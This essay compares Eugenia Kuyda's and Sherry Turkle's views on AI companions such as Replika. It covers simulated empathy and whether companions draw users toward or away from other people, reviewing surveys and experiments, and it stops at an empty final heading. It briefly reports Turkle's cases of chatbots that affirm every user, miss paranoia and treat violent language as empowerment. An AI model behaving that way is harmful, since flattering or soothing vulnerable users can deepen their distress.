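# Eugenia Kuyda and Sherry Turkle on AI Companions and Artificial Intimacy

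## Who Kuyda and Turkle are and how their dispute arose

Eugenia Kuyda and Sherry Turkle take opposing views of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to be a user's ongoing friend, confidant or partner. Kuyda is an entrepreneur whose company, Luka, released the companion app Replika in 2017. She thinks an AI friend can ease loneliness and help people reconnect with others, provided its makers build it for the user's long-term wellbeing. Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has studied people's attachments to computers for five decades. She thinks these programs only perform empathy, and that people who get used to the performance come to expect less of one another. They disagree about whether simulated empathy can help, how companions affect users' relationships with other people, and what companies build companions to maximise.

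### Replika and the wider use of AI for comfort

A new Replika user picks a name, a gender and a look for the companion, then types or talks to it. The software stores what the user tells it, uses it in later conversations and sends unprompted messages. Luka rebuilt the app in 2026 as Replika 2.0, with three-dimensional avatars and live video calls. The company promises on the Replika website that the app will complement human relationships, not replace them. A companion is a complement if it maintains or increases the user's contact with people, and a substitute if it replaces that contact. Much of the dispute is about whether Replika and its rivals prove to be complements or substitutes.

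Luka now advertises more than 42 million Replika users worldwide, while Fortune (2024) reported 2 million users and 500,000 paying subscribers. They must be counting different things, because The Jakarta Post's *Getting by in the pandemic with help from virtual friends* (2020) reported that more than seven million people had already downloaded the app by May 2020. Presumably Luka counts everyone who ever signed up, while Fortune counted only people using the app at the time. Fortune's figure is the better guide to how many people have a lasting relationship with a Replika, though it is now more than two years old.

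People also look for comfort in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. At the end of 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a third of a British sample had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that nearly one in ten did so weekly, as Dear notes in *Cuddling up to the computer*. According to the publisher's description of Turkle's 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, nearly a third of US adults and over 70% of teenagers rely on AI for companionship and emotional support. The description cites no survey, and "rely" is too strong if some of those people only tried it once or twice.

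### Kuyda: from a Moscow magazine to Replika and Wabi

Kuyda was born in Moscow, studied journalism and later attended the London Business School, according to Rödder (2026) in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*. In the 2000s she covered Moscow's party scene for the listings magazine Afisha. She told Quartz (2017) that Roman Mazurenko threw the best parties, and that she set out to write a cover story about him but became his friend instead. She then left journalism and founded Luka with people she had met through him. Luka's early bots, which recommended restaurants and forecast the weather, failed, according to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*.

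On 28 November 2015 a hit-and-run driver killed Mazurenko in Moscow. Kuyda went back through the thousands of text messages they had exchanged since 2008. Sisto writes in *Chatting With the Dead* that Kuyda, with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in mind, also asked Mazurenko's friends and relatives for their messages. She removed whatever was too personal, and she and her engineers used the rest to make a bot that wrote the way he had. People would now call it a griefbot, a chatbot made to speak like a particular dead person. Luka put the bot in its existing app, where anyone could talk to it. People who had never met Mazurenko then wrote in, some asking for a bot of someone they had lost and others for a bot of themselves.

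The Replika app that Luka released on 13 March 2017 contained nothing of Mazurenko, though accounts often conflate these events, as if Kuyda had built the app to replace her friend. It began blank and learned from the user's answers to its questions, with the aim of producing a digital double that could one day handle the user's scheduling and other chores. It also had a private side, which Quartz's reporter found more interesting than the double. Every day the app held a "session" in which it asked what had been good about the day and had the user rate their mood from 1 to 10. Psychologists had helped Luka phrase the questions so that people would open up. Users began telling the company that they had few friends and that nobody else would listen to them. The companion grew out of that private side, while the double became less prominent.

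Two features of the later product date from those first years. Luka modelled the bot's manner on the work of the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who taught that therapists should offer clients unconditional positive regard, or acceptance without judgement or conditions. Users also began to use the app for romance, which Kuyda says she had not planned. She told The Jakarta Post that Luka adapted the product after this began, and that talks with clinical psychologists had persuaded the company that it helped users cope with isolation. It is unclear how common romantic use is. In her October 2025 interview with Rödder, Kuyda said that, as far as the company knew, only a small number of people used Replika for romance, but Rödder pointed to the many users who describe such relationships on Reddit.

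Kuyda stepped down as Replika's chief executive in early 2025 and remains an adviser. Dmytro Klochko, another entrepreneur, has led the company since. Her views on how companies should build companions therefore no longer describe what Replika does, although Klochko uses similar language, saying that the app should help users to "flourish in real life". Kuyda's new company, Wabi, does not sell a companion. It raised $20 million in 2025 for a platform on which people make and share small apps, and on 19 October 2026 it publicly released an assistant that helps members of a group chat plan a trip or keep a shared calendar, as EconoTimes reported in *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026).

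### Turkle: from the Tamagotchi to the chatbot

Turkle took a joint doctorate in sociology and personality psychology at Harvard and is a licensed clinical psychologist. She joined MIT in the 1970s. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, a preface to a new edition of one of her books, she recalls telling the visiting psychoanalyst Erik Erikson that she was studying how computers change people's ideas about themselves. Erikson replied that engineers are not convinced people have an interior, because their work does not require one. Turkle now applies his remark to the designers of chatbots.

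Turkle's first book on computers, *The Second Self*, appeared in 1984. In the 1990s she turned to machines designed to elicit affection, which she calls relational artifacts. Owners of the Tamagotchi, a digital creature in a plastic egg, had to feed it, amuse it and clean up after it. Furbies came next, then the robot dog Aibo and Paro, a robot baby seal intended as company for old people. She found that children and their parents grew attached to even the crudest of these, and that the attachment came from the work of caring for them. As she puts it, "We nurture what we love, but we love what we nurture." This matters for her later argument because, if people can love a Tamagotchi, a user's love for a chatbot is no evidence that the chatbot offers anything in return.

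Turkle also noticed that people's justifications for the robots changed. At first they said a robot pet was better than nothing, for example because a grandmother was allergic to dogs. Soon they said it was better than a dog because it would never die.

In *Alone Together* (2011), Turkle combined this work on robots with a study of phones and social networks, and complained in the subtitle that people expect more from technology and less from each other. For *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), about the retreat from talk to text, she did fieldwork in homes, workplaces and schools and concluded that people most wanted to escape the stress of meeting face to face. She regards chatbots as the next step. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, she told Laine Perfas (2026) that people first talked to each other, then through machines, and now "just talk to machines". She calls the closeness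 people feel with machines that act as if they care "artificial intimacy", a term she used for the title of her book published on 29 September 2026. She has also experimented on herself, including with a ChatGPT imitation of her dead mother, which So (2026) describes in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives*.

Turkle's method has changed little over this time. She interviews people at length, watches them with the machines and writes up what she finds as case histories. Cooperman (2026) retells several in *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay with the same title as the new book. An eight-year-old boy in Chicago speaks to his grandparents in China on the same phone he uses for ChatGPT, and he has come to treat them and the chatbot alike, as personalities he reaches by phone. A man asks his chatbot whether he is emotionally withholding, and trusts its answer because it has no feelings of its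 own.

Interviews like Turkle's can show how a bond forms and what the person believes they are getting from it. They can also show a shift in standards, such as the move from "better than nothing" to "better", which a questionnaire on loneliness would probably miss. They don't show how many children think like the boy in Chicago. They also can't establish whether chatbots cause people to withdraw from others, because people who were already withdrawing may be the ones who take to chatbots. Case histories aren't enough to support some of Turkle's claims, such as her prediction that generations who grow up with an ever-agreeable machine in their pocket will not develop the capacity for human reciprocity. To test that, researchers would have to follow children for years and compare those who use chatbots heavily with similar children who do not. The interviews give researchers a reason to run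 such a study and a good idea of what to look for.

### What each of them holds

Kuyda thinks people need someone who is always there, knows them and helps them make good decisions, and that many people have nobody like that. She thinks a companion can fill the role without passing for human. Replika tells its users that it is an AI, she says, and people also have deep relationships with dogs and cats. She points out that the epidemic of loneliness began before companion apps existed, and she thinks the apps could help to end it, though she grants that they can also isolate people. She compares the technology to a knife, which can be used to kill somebody or to make a salad for a friend, and she holds the founders who build it responsible for the outcome. She would rather see the industry develop standards with researchers than have legislators impose them, and she wants companies to judge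 a companion by a "human flourishing" metric, which measures how its users' lives go.

For Turkle, empathy means putting yourself in someone's place, caring that you are there and committing to stay. She argues that a chatbot has no life for the user to be part of, and that it does not care whether the user leaves to cook dinner or to commit suicide. It offers pretend empathy, because it expresses understanding but feels nothing. She calls a chatbot's use of the word "I" the original sin of the technology, since it invites people to respond to someone who is not there. She also thinks relationships need friction, by which she means disagreement, the risk of rejection and another person's demands, and that people who spend their time with a machine that provides none of this lose practice at it. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that they also begin to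 judge other people by what a chatbot can deliver. In response to the argument that there are too few therapists, she says that governments have cut funding for therapy and social work, and that the technology industry is now selling a remedy for a shortage it helped create.

### The record of contact between them

Kuyda and Turkle both appear in The New York Times' *Riding Out Quarantine With a Chatbot Friend* (2020), a story by Cade Metz from the first months of the pandemic. Half a million people had downloaded Replika that April, its largest monthly gain until then. Metz quoted Kuyda on Mazurenko and on the bot's faults. She said it sometimes gave advice no therapist would give, and she worried it might respond badly to a user with suicidal thoughts. Metz quoted Turkle as saying that talking to a machine does not develop "the emotional muscles" people need for real dialogue with one another.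 Each spoke to Metz, and neither responds to the other in the story.

The call from the *Times* did lead Turkle to try the product. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, she describes creating a Replika, naming it Kate and asking whether it ever got lonely. It replied that it sometimes did, and when she asked what that felt like, it answered "warm and fuzzy". Turkle took this as proof that the program had no idea what it was talking about, and wrote that such a chatbot could "only disorient and disappoint". One short exchange with the software of 2020 is weak evidence for that forecast, and her own later experience counts against it. When she showed ChatGPT's new voice to her college classmates at a reunion in June 2024, its sympathy surprised even her, and in the following days they asked her to help them install it. She did not soften her view. Her main objection had always been that nobody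 is there, and making the machine more fluent does not change that.

Turkle has since named Replika again, but as one product among several. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends*, a report on her keynote at a Harvard conference on AI and democracy in December 2023, lists it with Aibo and Paro among the technologies she has researched. Her March 2024 MIT essay, "Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?", groups it with Xiaoice, ChatGPT, Pi and Woebot, according to the summary in GiveCare wiki's *Turkle — Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?*. Cooperman's account of the 2026 book mentions neither Replika nor Kuyda, though the book itself may.

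Kuyda is not known to have replied to Turkle by name, and no public debate between the two has come to light. Rödder's interview with Kuyda was presented in its headline as Replika's founder answering her critics, but Turkle's name does not come up in it. Rödder cited "many experts" instead. When Rödder suggested that people who replace their friends with AI may well end up isolated, Kuyda said, "I'm not saying that's good – but it can be both."

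## Whether simulated empathy can help when nobody feels it

### Kuyda's argument from acceptance

Kuyda explained the idea behind Replika in an August 2024 interview with The Verge, a technology news site. She argued that many people have no relationship in which someone accepts them as they are, and that being accepted allows people to change. In her view, a program can help people by giving them the experience of acceptance, even though it feels nothing.

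In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2020 episode *Eugenia Kuyda*, Kuyda said the most precious thing people can give each other is "deep empathetic understanding", the feeling that someone sees you for who you are. She combined this with Rogers's unconditional positive regard and with trust that the other person is inclined to grow. Such acceptance helps people accept themselves, she said, and paradoxically this is when they begin to change in fundamental ways. She called this the ultimate therapeutic relationship and perhaps a definition of love. It also explains why she doesn't equate loneliness with a lack of company. She said people in long relationships can be lonely too if the other person doesn't really understand them.

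In The Verge, Kuyda gave two reasons to think a program can offer acceptance, which most people would agree helps. She said that therapists offer "empathy for hire", and their clients benefit even though they know they are paying for it. She also said that users supply half the story themselves, so the software doesn't have to provide everything they get from the relationship.

The comparison with therapists shows that empathy can help when it isn't free or spontaneous, but not that it can help when nobody feels it. A therapist who is paid for their time may still worry about a client on the way home. Kuyda needs an example of a therapist who feels nothing but says the right things, and whose client gets better anyway. Some therapists must be like that, at least on bad days, and some of their clients presumably never notice.

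Luka collected some evidence that talking to a Replika helps. It asked users whether a conversation had made them feel better, worse or the same, and Kuyda told the Lex Fridman Podcast that 80% of conversations made people feel better. Without a comparison group, the figure doesn't show whether an hour spent writing in a diary would have helped as much. People who disliked talking to a Replika had also probably stopped before Luka could ask them. Turkle agrees that chatbots comfort people, but she says this is part of the problem.

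### Turkle's argument from standing

Turkle defines empathy to include caring and a commitment to stay, which rules out a chatbot from the start. She gives two kinds of reasons, which she tends to run together. The first concerns experience. Turkle writes in her preface that a program has no body and no human life cycle, and so has "no standing to talk about loss, love, passion, or joy". In the abstract of a 2023 Harvard lecture, she similarly argued that programs can only simulate empathy because they "have not known the arc of human life". The second concerns commitment, because a chatbot risks nothing in the conversation.

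The argument from experience is the weaker of the two. People console friends over losses they have never had themselves, and the friends don't usually think the sympathy is fake. But it would be strange for a friend not to care at all how things turned out, however well they understood grief.

Turkle says she made the point about standing to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in autumn 2023, expecting him to agree that a machine could not be a psychotherapist. Schmidt answered that it would have access to every paper on anxiety and know everything the greatest therapists had said about depression. She was stunned that he treated conversation as a transfer of information.

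Turkle traces the mistake to Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed judging machine intelligence by whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In her account, his test became the gold standard because it was concrete and measurable, though it left out the body and the social world that human intelligence depends on. Calling a chatbot empathic repeats the mistake of defining a capacity by its performance. People then start to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough", in the words of MIT's page for Turkle's book.

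*Rethinking empathy in the age of AI*, a preprint, observes that established models of empathy centre on the empathiser's embodied emotional experience, which AI lacks, and proposes an alternative definition. Turkle would see this as surrender, but a new definition is harmless if it captures what people wanted from empathy. With intelligence, people often want only the output, since a correct proof is correct whatever produced it. If people who confide in someone want that person to feel something, the output is only part of what they want. The Turing parallel can't show that they want this, though an experiment might.

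### Why the word "I" matters to her

Turkle calls the chatbot's "I" an original sin because she thinks it makes a claim to personhood. People who name their cars are anthropomorphizing an object that makes no such claim, whereas chatbots, she writes in the 2026 book, "demand to be treated as sentient and caring". She believes people are biologically wired to respond when something calls itself "I".

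Knowing that a chatbot is a program does little to stop people from confiding in it. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of Turkle's book, Gleick retells the story of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. One version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rearranging the user's words into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how it worked, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. If a chatbot's "I" deceives people like her, it does so without giving them a false belief about what they are talking to.

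ELIZA is an awkward example for Turkle because in the sample conversation that Gleick reprints, the program never calls itself "I", though it does say "me". Children also loved Tamagotchis, which could not talk at all. People evidently become attached to machines with or without the pronoun, so removing it might change less than she hopes. Her objection is better read as one about honesty. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is saying something false, because nobody is sorry, whereas it can truthfully write "Many people sleep badly after a death."

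Kuyda and Turkle both assume that AI companions aren't conscious. Kuyda told The Verge that the system is "just a model". The biologist Richard Dawkins, however, whose essays of May 2026 Gleick discusses, decided after long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that it was conscious. Kuyda and Turkle disagree about how much a user loses when a companion isn't conscious.

### What Rogers required

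Kuyda's account of acceptance comes from Rogers, and his full theory is less convenient for her than the part she uses. In "The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change" (1957), he listed six conditions:

1. Two people are in psychological contact.
2. One of them, the client, is in a state of incongruence, which leaves them vulnerable or anxious.
3. The other, the therapist, is genuine in the relationship and doesn't hide behind a front.
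4. The therapist experiences unconditional positive regard for the client.
5. The therapist experiences an empathic understanding of how things look to the client, and tries to communicate it.
6. The client perceives this regard and understanding, at least to a minimal degree.

If these conditions hold for long enough, Rogers claimed, the client will change, and no others are needed.

Kuyda's summary includes regard and understanding but leaves out genuineness. A chatbot can't be genuine in Rogers's sense, because it has no feelings to be open about or hide. It also can't meet his fourth and fifth conditions, regard and understanding, because he worded them as things the therapist experiences. Taken literally, Rogers's conditions therefore support Turkle's position.

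Kuyda could defend her position with Rogers's sixth condition, that a therapist's acceptance helps only if the client perceives it. Perhaps the perception alone is what helps, and therapists have to be genuine only because people are bad at faking acceptance week after week. If so, a machine that could keep up the performance would help just as much. Weizenbaum found something similar by accident. He had modelled ELIZA's therapist on Rogers's approach because such a therapist can get by with reflecting the client's own words, and users felt understood even though the program didn't understand them.

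Rogers's work can't settle which reading is right. In the therapy he studied, therapists felt the acceptance that their clients perceived, and he offered his conditions as hypotheses for others to test. Kuyda's argument also requires users to feel accepted even while they remember that they are talking to a machine, because Replika tells them that it is an AI.

### Experiments that change only the label

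Psychologists can test this by having an AI write replies and telling some people that a human wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine such studies with 6,282 participants. An AI responded to participants' descriptions of emotional situations, and the researchers labelled its responses as coming from a person or an AI. In Study 1a, they randomly assigned one of the two labels to each of 725 participants, according to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* by Zhao (2025), who set out to repeat the study with fewer people and a different language model.

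Participants rated the responses as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, when they thought a person had written them. The result held when Rubin and colleagues changed the length of the responses, the delay before them and the language model. Participants who saw the human label but suspected that AI had helped also gave lower ratings. When people wanted emotional engagement and could choose, they consistently chose a human. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's response when a chatbot's was available immediately.

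The gap came mainly from responses that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings or caring about them. This is close to what Turkle would predict. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine understands their situation, but much less willing to believe that it feels for them.

But the same result helps Kuyda. An AI also wrote the responses labeled as human, so nobody felt anything for the participants who received them. Those participants felt better than the others because of what they believed. At least in the short run, then, the comfort depends on the recipient believing that someone cares, even if nobody does. This is uncomfortable for a company that promises to tell its users the truth, because it suggests that Replika would comfort people more if it lied to them.

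The studies also compare a machine's response with the same response from a person, but for someone alone at two in the morning, the alternative is no response at all. The machine's response can still be worth having, even if it loses some of its value when people learn that a machine wrote it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports that Desmond Ong, one of Rubin's co-authors, counts AI's constant availability as part of an "AI advantage".

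In their review *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), Ong, Goldenberg and Inzlicht found that people rate language written by AI as more empathic than language written by humans, but rate any text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it. People still prefer empathy from a human, even when they rate the AI's language as more empathic. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes an experiment in which trainee therapists showed a similar bias, rating conversations about depression and anxiety differently depending on whether they were labeled as AI-written. The sample was small and mostly female graduate students.

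In two older experiments, however, believing that the partner was a machine did no harm. Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Ho and colleagues (2018) found that people who talked about their feelings benefited equally whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. Both experiments concern what people get from speaking, while Rubin's studies concern what they get from the reply. A machine may be good to confide in but a poor source of sympathy. If so, part of what Replika's users value could come from having somewhere to talk, and the program's show of empathy could add less than Kuyda thinks.

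These experiments differ from a year with a companion because the participants judged brief exchanges, and most of them had not sought out an artificial friend. People who pay for Replika have, and they probably mind the label less than the average participant. They may mind it even less as they get used to the app, or more when they badly need someone. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

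### The case for empathic AI and Turkle's best answer

*In praise of empathic AI*, published by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues in February 2024, is the most direct academic defence of Kuyda's position, although it is about chatbots in general. They argue that what matters for human welfare is whether users feel heard and cared for, and they decline to discuss whether an AI can really be empathic. They compare chatbot users to television viewers, who become involved with characters they know are fictional.

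They also point out that human empathy is unreliable. People tire of it, avoid empathising with strangers, favour members of their own group, and will even treat others unfairly for the sake of someone they feel for. When they gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic experiments, it showed none of these tendencies, though this was an informal trial of one chatbot and tested only its written responses. The comparison is still a fair objection to Turkle, whose description of empathy fits a devoted friend better than an overworked doctor. One of them, the psychologist Paul Bloom, has since gone further, arguing in a New Yorker essay that Nautilus quotes that a chatbot can be "better company than many real people".

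Inzlicht and colleagues make large concessions in their defence. They say that it is dishonest and manipulative to offer artificial empathy without telling people what it is. They also allow, following the neuroscientist Anat Perry, that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make the effort for them in particular. Inzlicht (2024) explains in *The Anti-Anti Approach* that the paper was largely an answer to Perry's criticism of faked empathy. Perry later co-authored Rubin's studies, and their results support her view to a good extent. Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find ordinary human sympathy grudging, which is close to Turkle's argument about friction.

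Turkle could reply that care is meant to do more than make someone feel cared for. When a friend says "I'm here for you", the words are comforting partly because you can expect the friend to act on them. The friend will probably ring tomorrow, and will notice if you stop answering. The same words from a chatbot may produce the same feeling, but nobody will act on them. A questionnaire filled in straight after the conversation would miss this difference, which appears only when the person needs more than words. This is the practical side of Turkle's insistence on "committing to stay the course", and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

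Turkle also claims that the lack of anyone who cares already does harm. Chatbots, she writes, follow a "golden rule" of neutralising negative feelings, soothing anxiety and affirming the user. In the cases she studied, the chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm", because they missed paranoia and disordered thinking and treated violent language as a sign of empowerment. Inzlicht and colleagues see the same danger and say it is an open question whether AI can show the moral discernment that good empathy needs.

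These cases are good evidence against chatbots that soothe everybody, but weaker evidence that the problem is their lack of feeling. Developers could train a chatbot to recognise paranoia and stop agreeing with it, and the chatbot would still feel nothing. Loving relatives sometimes miss the signs too. The argument about commitment is harder to address through better design. A company could have its app alert a relative or a crisis line, but then the person who answers would be doing the caring.

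### Two bots of the dead

Kuyda and Turkle have both talked to a machine that imitated someone they had lost. *Communing with the Dead Online* (Krueger and Osler, 2022) reports that Kuyda's team trained the neural network behind Roman Mazurenko's bot on his messages and over 30 million lines of Russian text. Kuyda later wanted Replika to give other people the acceptance Mazurenko had given her. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that she grew up lonely and that, when she was about 25, she and Mazurenko stayed outdoors talking through a summer night, and she felt for the first time that someone could see her for who she was. She said the friendship gave her "tremendous power" to change because she didn't have to pretend with him. Her theory of acceptance therefore came from her friendship with a person who, as far as anyone can tell, did accept her.

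Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2016 that Kuyda still talked to the bot about once a week and said it helped her answer questions about who Mazurenko had been. Other people mainly confided in it, and Newton concluded that its real purpose was to listen.

Turkle's loss was older and less settled. Her mother, Harriet, died of cancer in 1968, when Turkle was in college. Harriet had hidden the illness, and the two had begun to grow apart and never had the chance to make up. More than fifty years later, as So describes, her research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir, *The Empathy Diaries*, and told it to play Harriet. It could mention summers at Rockaway and the Christmas lights that mother and daughter had gone to see despite being Jewish. Asked whether she was safe in the afterlife, "Harriet" described a quiet, warm morning by the sea. The words sounded wrong to Turkle, sentimental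 and full of clichés, but she kept looking at the screen and asking questions, such as why her mother had left her father.

Turkle's experience with ChatGPT is a better test of pretend empathy than Kuyda's with the Mazurenko bot, because the performance was almost all ChatGPT had to offer. Mazurenko's bot drew on messages he had written, so a user could learn something about him from it. ChatGPT drew on Turkle's own book, and whatever it said about the divorce was either something she had already written or something it made up. It could tell her nothing new about her mother's reasons, and she was especially well placed to know that. The performance still held her attention, even though she thought it was bad.

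Krueger and Osler would not find this alarming. They argue that people who use such bots take a fictionalist stance, going along with the conversation while knowing that it isn't real. The bot provides only a "thin reciprocity", too thin to replace the dead person, but it may help users keep up a bond with someone they have lost. Turkle's session partly fits this description, since she never believed that her mother was speaking. But people can usually put a fiction down, and it doesn't usually prompt them to ask the question they most wanted to ask a parent.

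How much a person gets from such a bot may depend on their background and attitude toward it. Mazurenko's parents both tried the one Kuyda had made. His mother told Newton she was getting to know her son better by reading what he had thought about things, and she was grateful for it. His father, who had a technical education, said he knew it was just a program and found its answers hard to read.

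## Whether companions lead people towards or away from one another

Kuyda expects companions to bring people back to one another, while Turkle expects them to keep people apart. Someone who feels better after an hour with a Replika may then ring a friend, or may no longer feel the need to. Kuyda and Turkle each explain how the effect they expect would happen, and researchers have now tested parts of both explanations.

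### Two causal chains

Kuyda argues that being accepted by a companion raises users' self-esteem, which makes it easier for them to approach other people. In her 2024 interview with The Verge, she called Replika a "stepping stone" to a relationship with a person. She sees it as no more a rival to friends than a dog is, since people who come home to a dog still want to see their friends.

The comparison with a dog suits some users better than others. Unlike a dog, Replika can flirt or discuss a row at work. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 estimate that around half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with it, far more than the small number Kuyda spoke of in 2025. Most people want only one partner at a time, so a romantic AI companion may take the place of a human partner.

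Turkle argues that people who get used to a chatbot that is always available and interested become impatient with friction. They expect less of one another and avoid difficult conversations, so they get less practice at empathy. In NPR's *A tech CEO and a psychologist weigh in on AI chatbots*, which draws on a 2024 interview, she describes a man in a stable marriage whose wife is busy with work and the children. He texts with an avatar that admires him and tells him he is absolutely right, and he feels free to tell it things he wouldn't tell other people. Turkle objects that he risks nothing in telling it these things, and that "vulnerability is really where empathy is born". She accepts that friction is stressful but thinks people need that stress.

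They also disagree about rejection. Kuyda thinks a companion should never leave its user, which fits her theory, since acceptance that the user could lose would not be unconditional. Turkle thinks the risk of rejection is part of what people learn from relationships. People who know that a friend might leave have a reason to apologise and to notice when they have become tiresome. In Kuyda's favour, good parents don't leave their children either, and few people think this makes the children worse at friendship. But parents do say no, and they send their children out to meet other people. A companion that never leaves could do the same, or it could just be the easiest company available.

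### Two users

Kuyda told The Verge about a man who went through a hard divorce and took a Replika as a romantic companion. He later met a girlfriend, and the Replika became a friend again, whom he still sometimes talks to. New York Magazine interviewed Denise Valenciano, a 30-year-old in San Diego who left her boyfriend within two months of downloading the app and called herself "happily retired from human relationships".

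We can't tell from either case what effect the app had, though they seem to support opposite sides. Plenty of people find a new partner after a divorce, and this man might have met his girlfriend without Replika. Valenciano said that she had been sexually abused and that her companion had helped her break free of a lifetime of toxic relationships. If her relationship with her boyfriend was part of that pattern, leaving him may have been the best thing she could do. The retirement she announced at 30 also may not last.

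How the cases reached the public also matters. Kuyda chose hers from among millions of users, and the magazine's reporter found people through forums for chatbot devotees. The magazine article also describes a 52-year-old woman who took up dance classes, the violin and hiking because she had a companion to share them with. She said the only downside was being reminded of what her real life lacked.

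### What Replika's student users reported

Kuyda also cites a Stanford survey, which was for some time the best evidence for her view. In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month, and they reported the results in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). They recruited the students by email from a list of the app's users and gave each a $20 gift card. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence funded the work through a seed grant, according to their *Author Correction* (2024).

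Ninety per cent of the students counted as lonely on a standard scale, though 90% also felt they had medium to high support from others. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers also asked how the app had affected students' relationships with people, and sorted the answers into "stimulation" and "displacement", which correspond roughly to complement and substitute. Among the other 976 students, 23% reported stimulation, 8% reported displacement and 69% reported neither. Among the thirty, 37% reported stimulation and 13% reported displacement.

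The ratio of nearly three to one supports Kuyda's position, but it comes from less than a third of the students. The survey had no control group, so it can't show how the same students would have fared without Replika. Some lonely students make friends as the year goes on, and those using Replika at the time might credit the app. Students who were disappointed by it may also have quit within a month, which would have made them ineligible for the survey. Users would also find it hard to notice displacement in themselves, because it consists largely of things they didn't do, such as phoning a friend. The survey does show that some users sincerely believe Replika improved their dealings with people, and one wrote of having learned with it "to be more empathetic and human".

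### Relief in the moment

Experiments can answer the question about cause, at least over short periods. De Freitas and colleagues began studying this after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that the app made people less lonely. Harvard Business School partly funded the research. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. Participants underestimated how much it would help. In another, week-long experiment, a companion again reduced loneliness consistently.

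They then varied the chatbot to find out why it worked. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill, which supports the start of Kuyda's chain. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor, told Schoenberger for an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a state that urges people to seek company, much as hunger urges them to eat. If a companion takes away the feeling, it may also take away the urge to call anyone. Kuyda would therefore expect to see momentary relief just before a user goes out to meet people, while Turkle would expect to see the same relief just before a user stays in.

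Relief after each chat doesn't necessarily reduce loneliness overall, either. selfctrl's newsletter *can chatbots cure loneliness* describes an experiment in which students talked to a chatbot every day for two weeks. Their mood improved compared with that of students who kept a journal, but their loneliness fell no further. Students paired with another person did better.

### Three or four weeks of assigned use

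The most direct trial of Replika found almost no effect on users' social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging) or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. Princeton University and the US National Science Foundation supported the research.

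The Replika group did report a greater desire to connect after one week and after two, though the difference had gone by the end. This seems to fit one step in Kuyda's argument, but the scale measured how much people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support, or company at that moment. High scores could come from people who were about to seek company or from people who were simply missing it. The trial also doesn't show whether Replika affected self-esteem, because Guingrich and Graziano used their weekly measurements of it only to predict who would see Replika as humanlike.

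Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on social health. That is a reason to be cautious about the Stanford survey, which relied on the same kind of self-report. The trial also provides little evidence for Turkle's view. Using Replika for ten minutes a day did no harm to participants' relationships that the questionnaires could detect. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. But the researchers paid these participants to use a companion, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

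*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers came from MIT and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chatbot they tested. They asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Turkle might recognise that combination, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the changes could equally have come from the holidays or the season, as the researchers acknowledge.

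The result people usually quote from this trial is that those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The associations were small, and participants chose how long to talk, so someone having a bad month may well have talked for longer. The researchers did assign the topic of conversation. After accounting for time spent, they found that people assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier but also less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything. Neither chain predicts that combination. Participants also averaged just over five minutes a day, far less than the hours some people spend with a companion.

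### A year of use, and two weeks without

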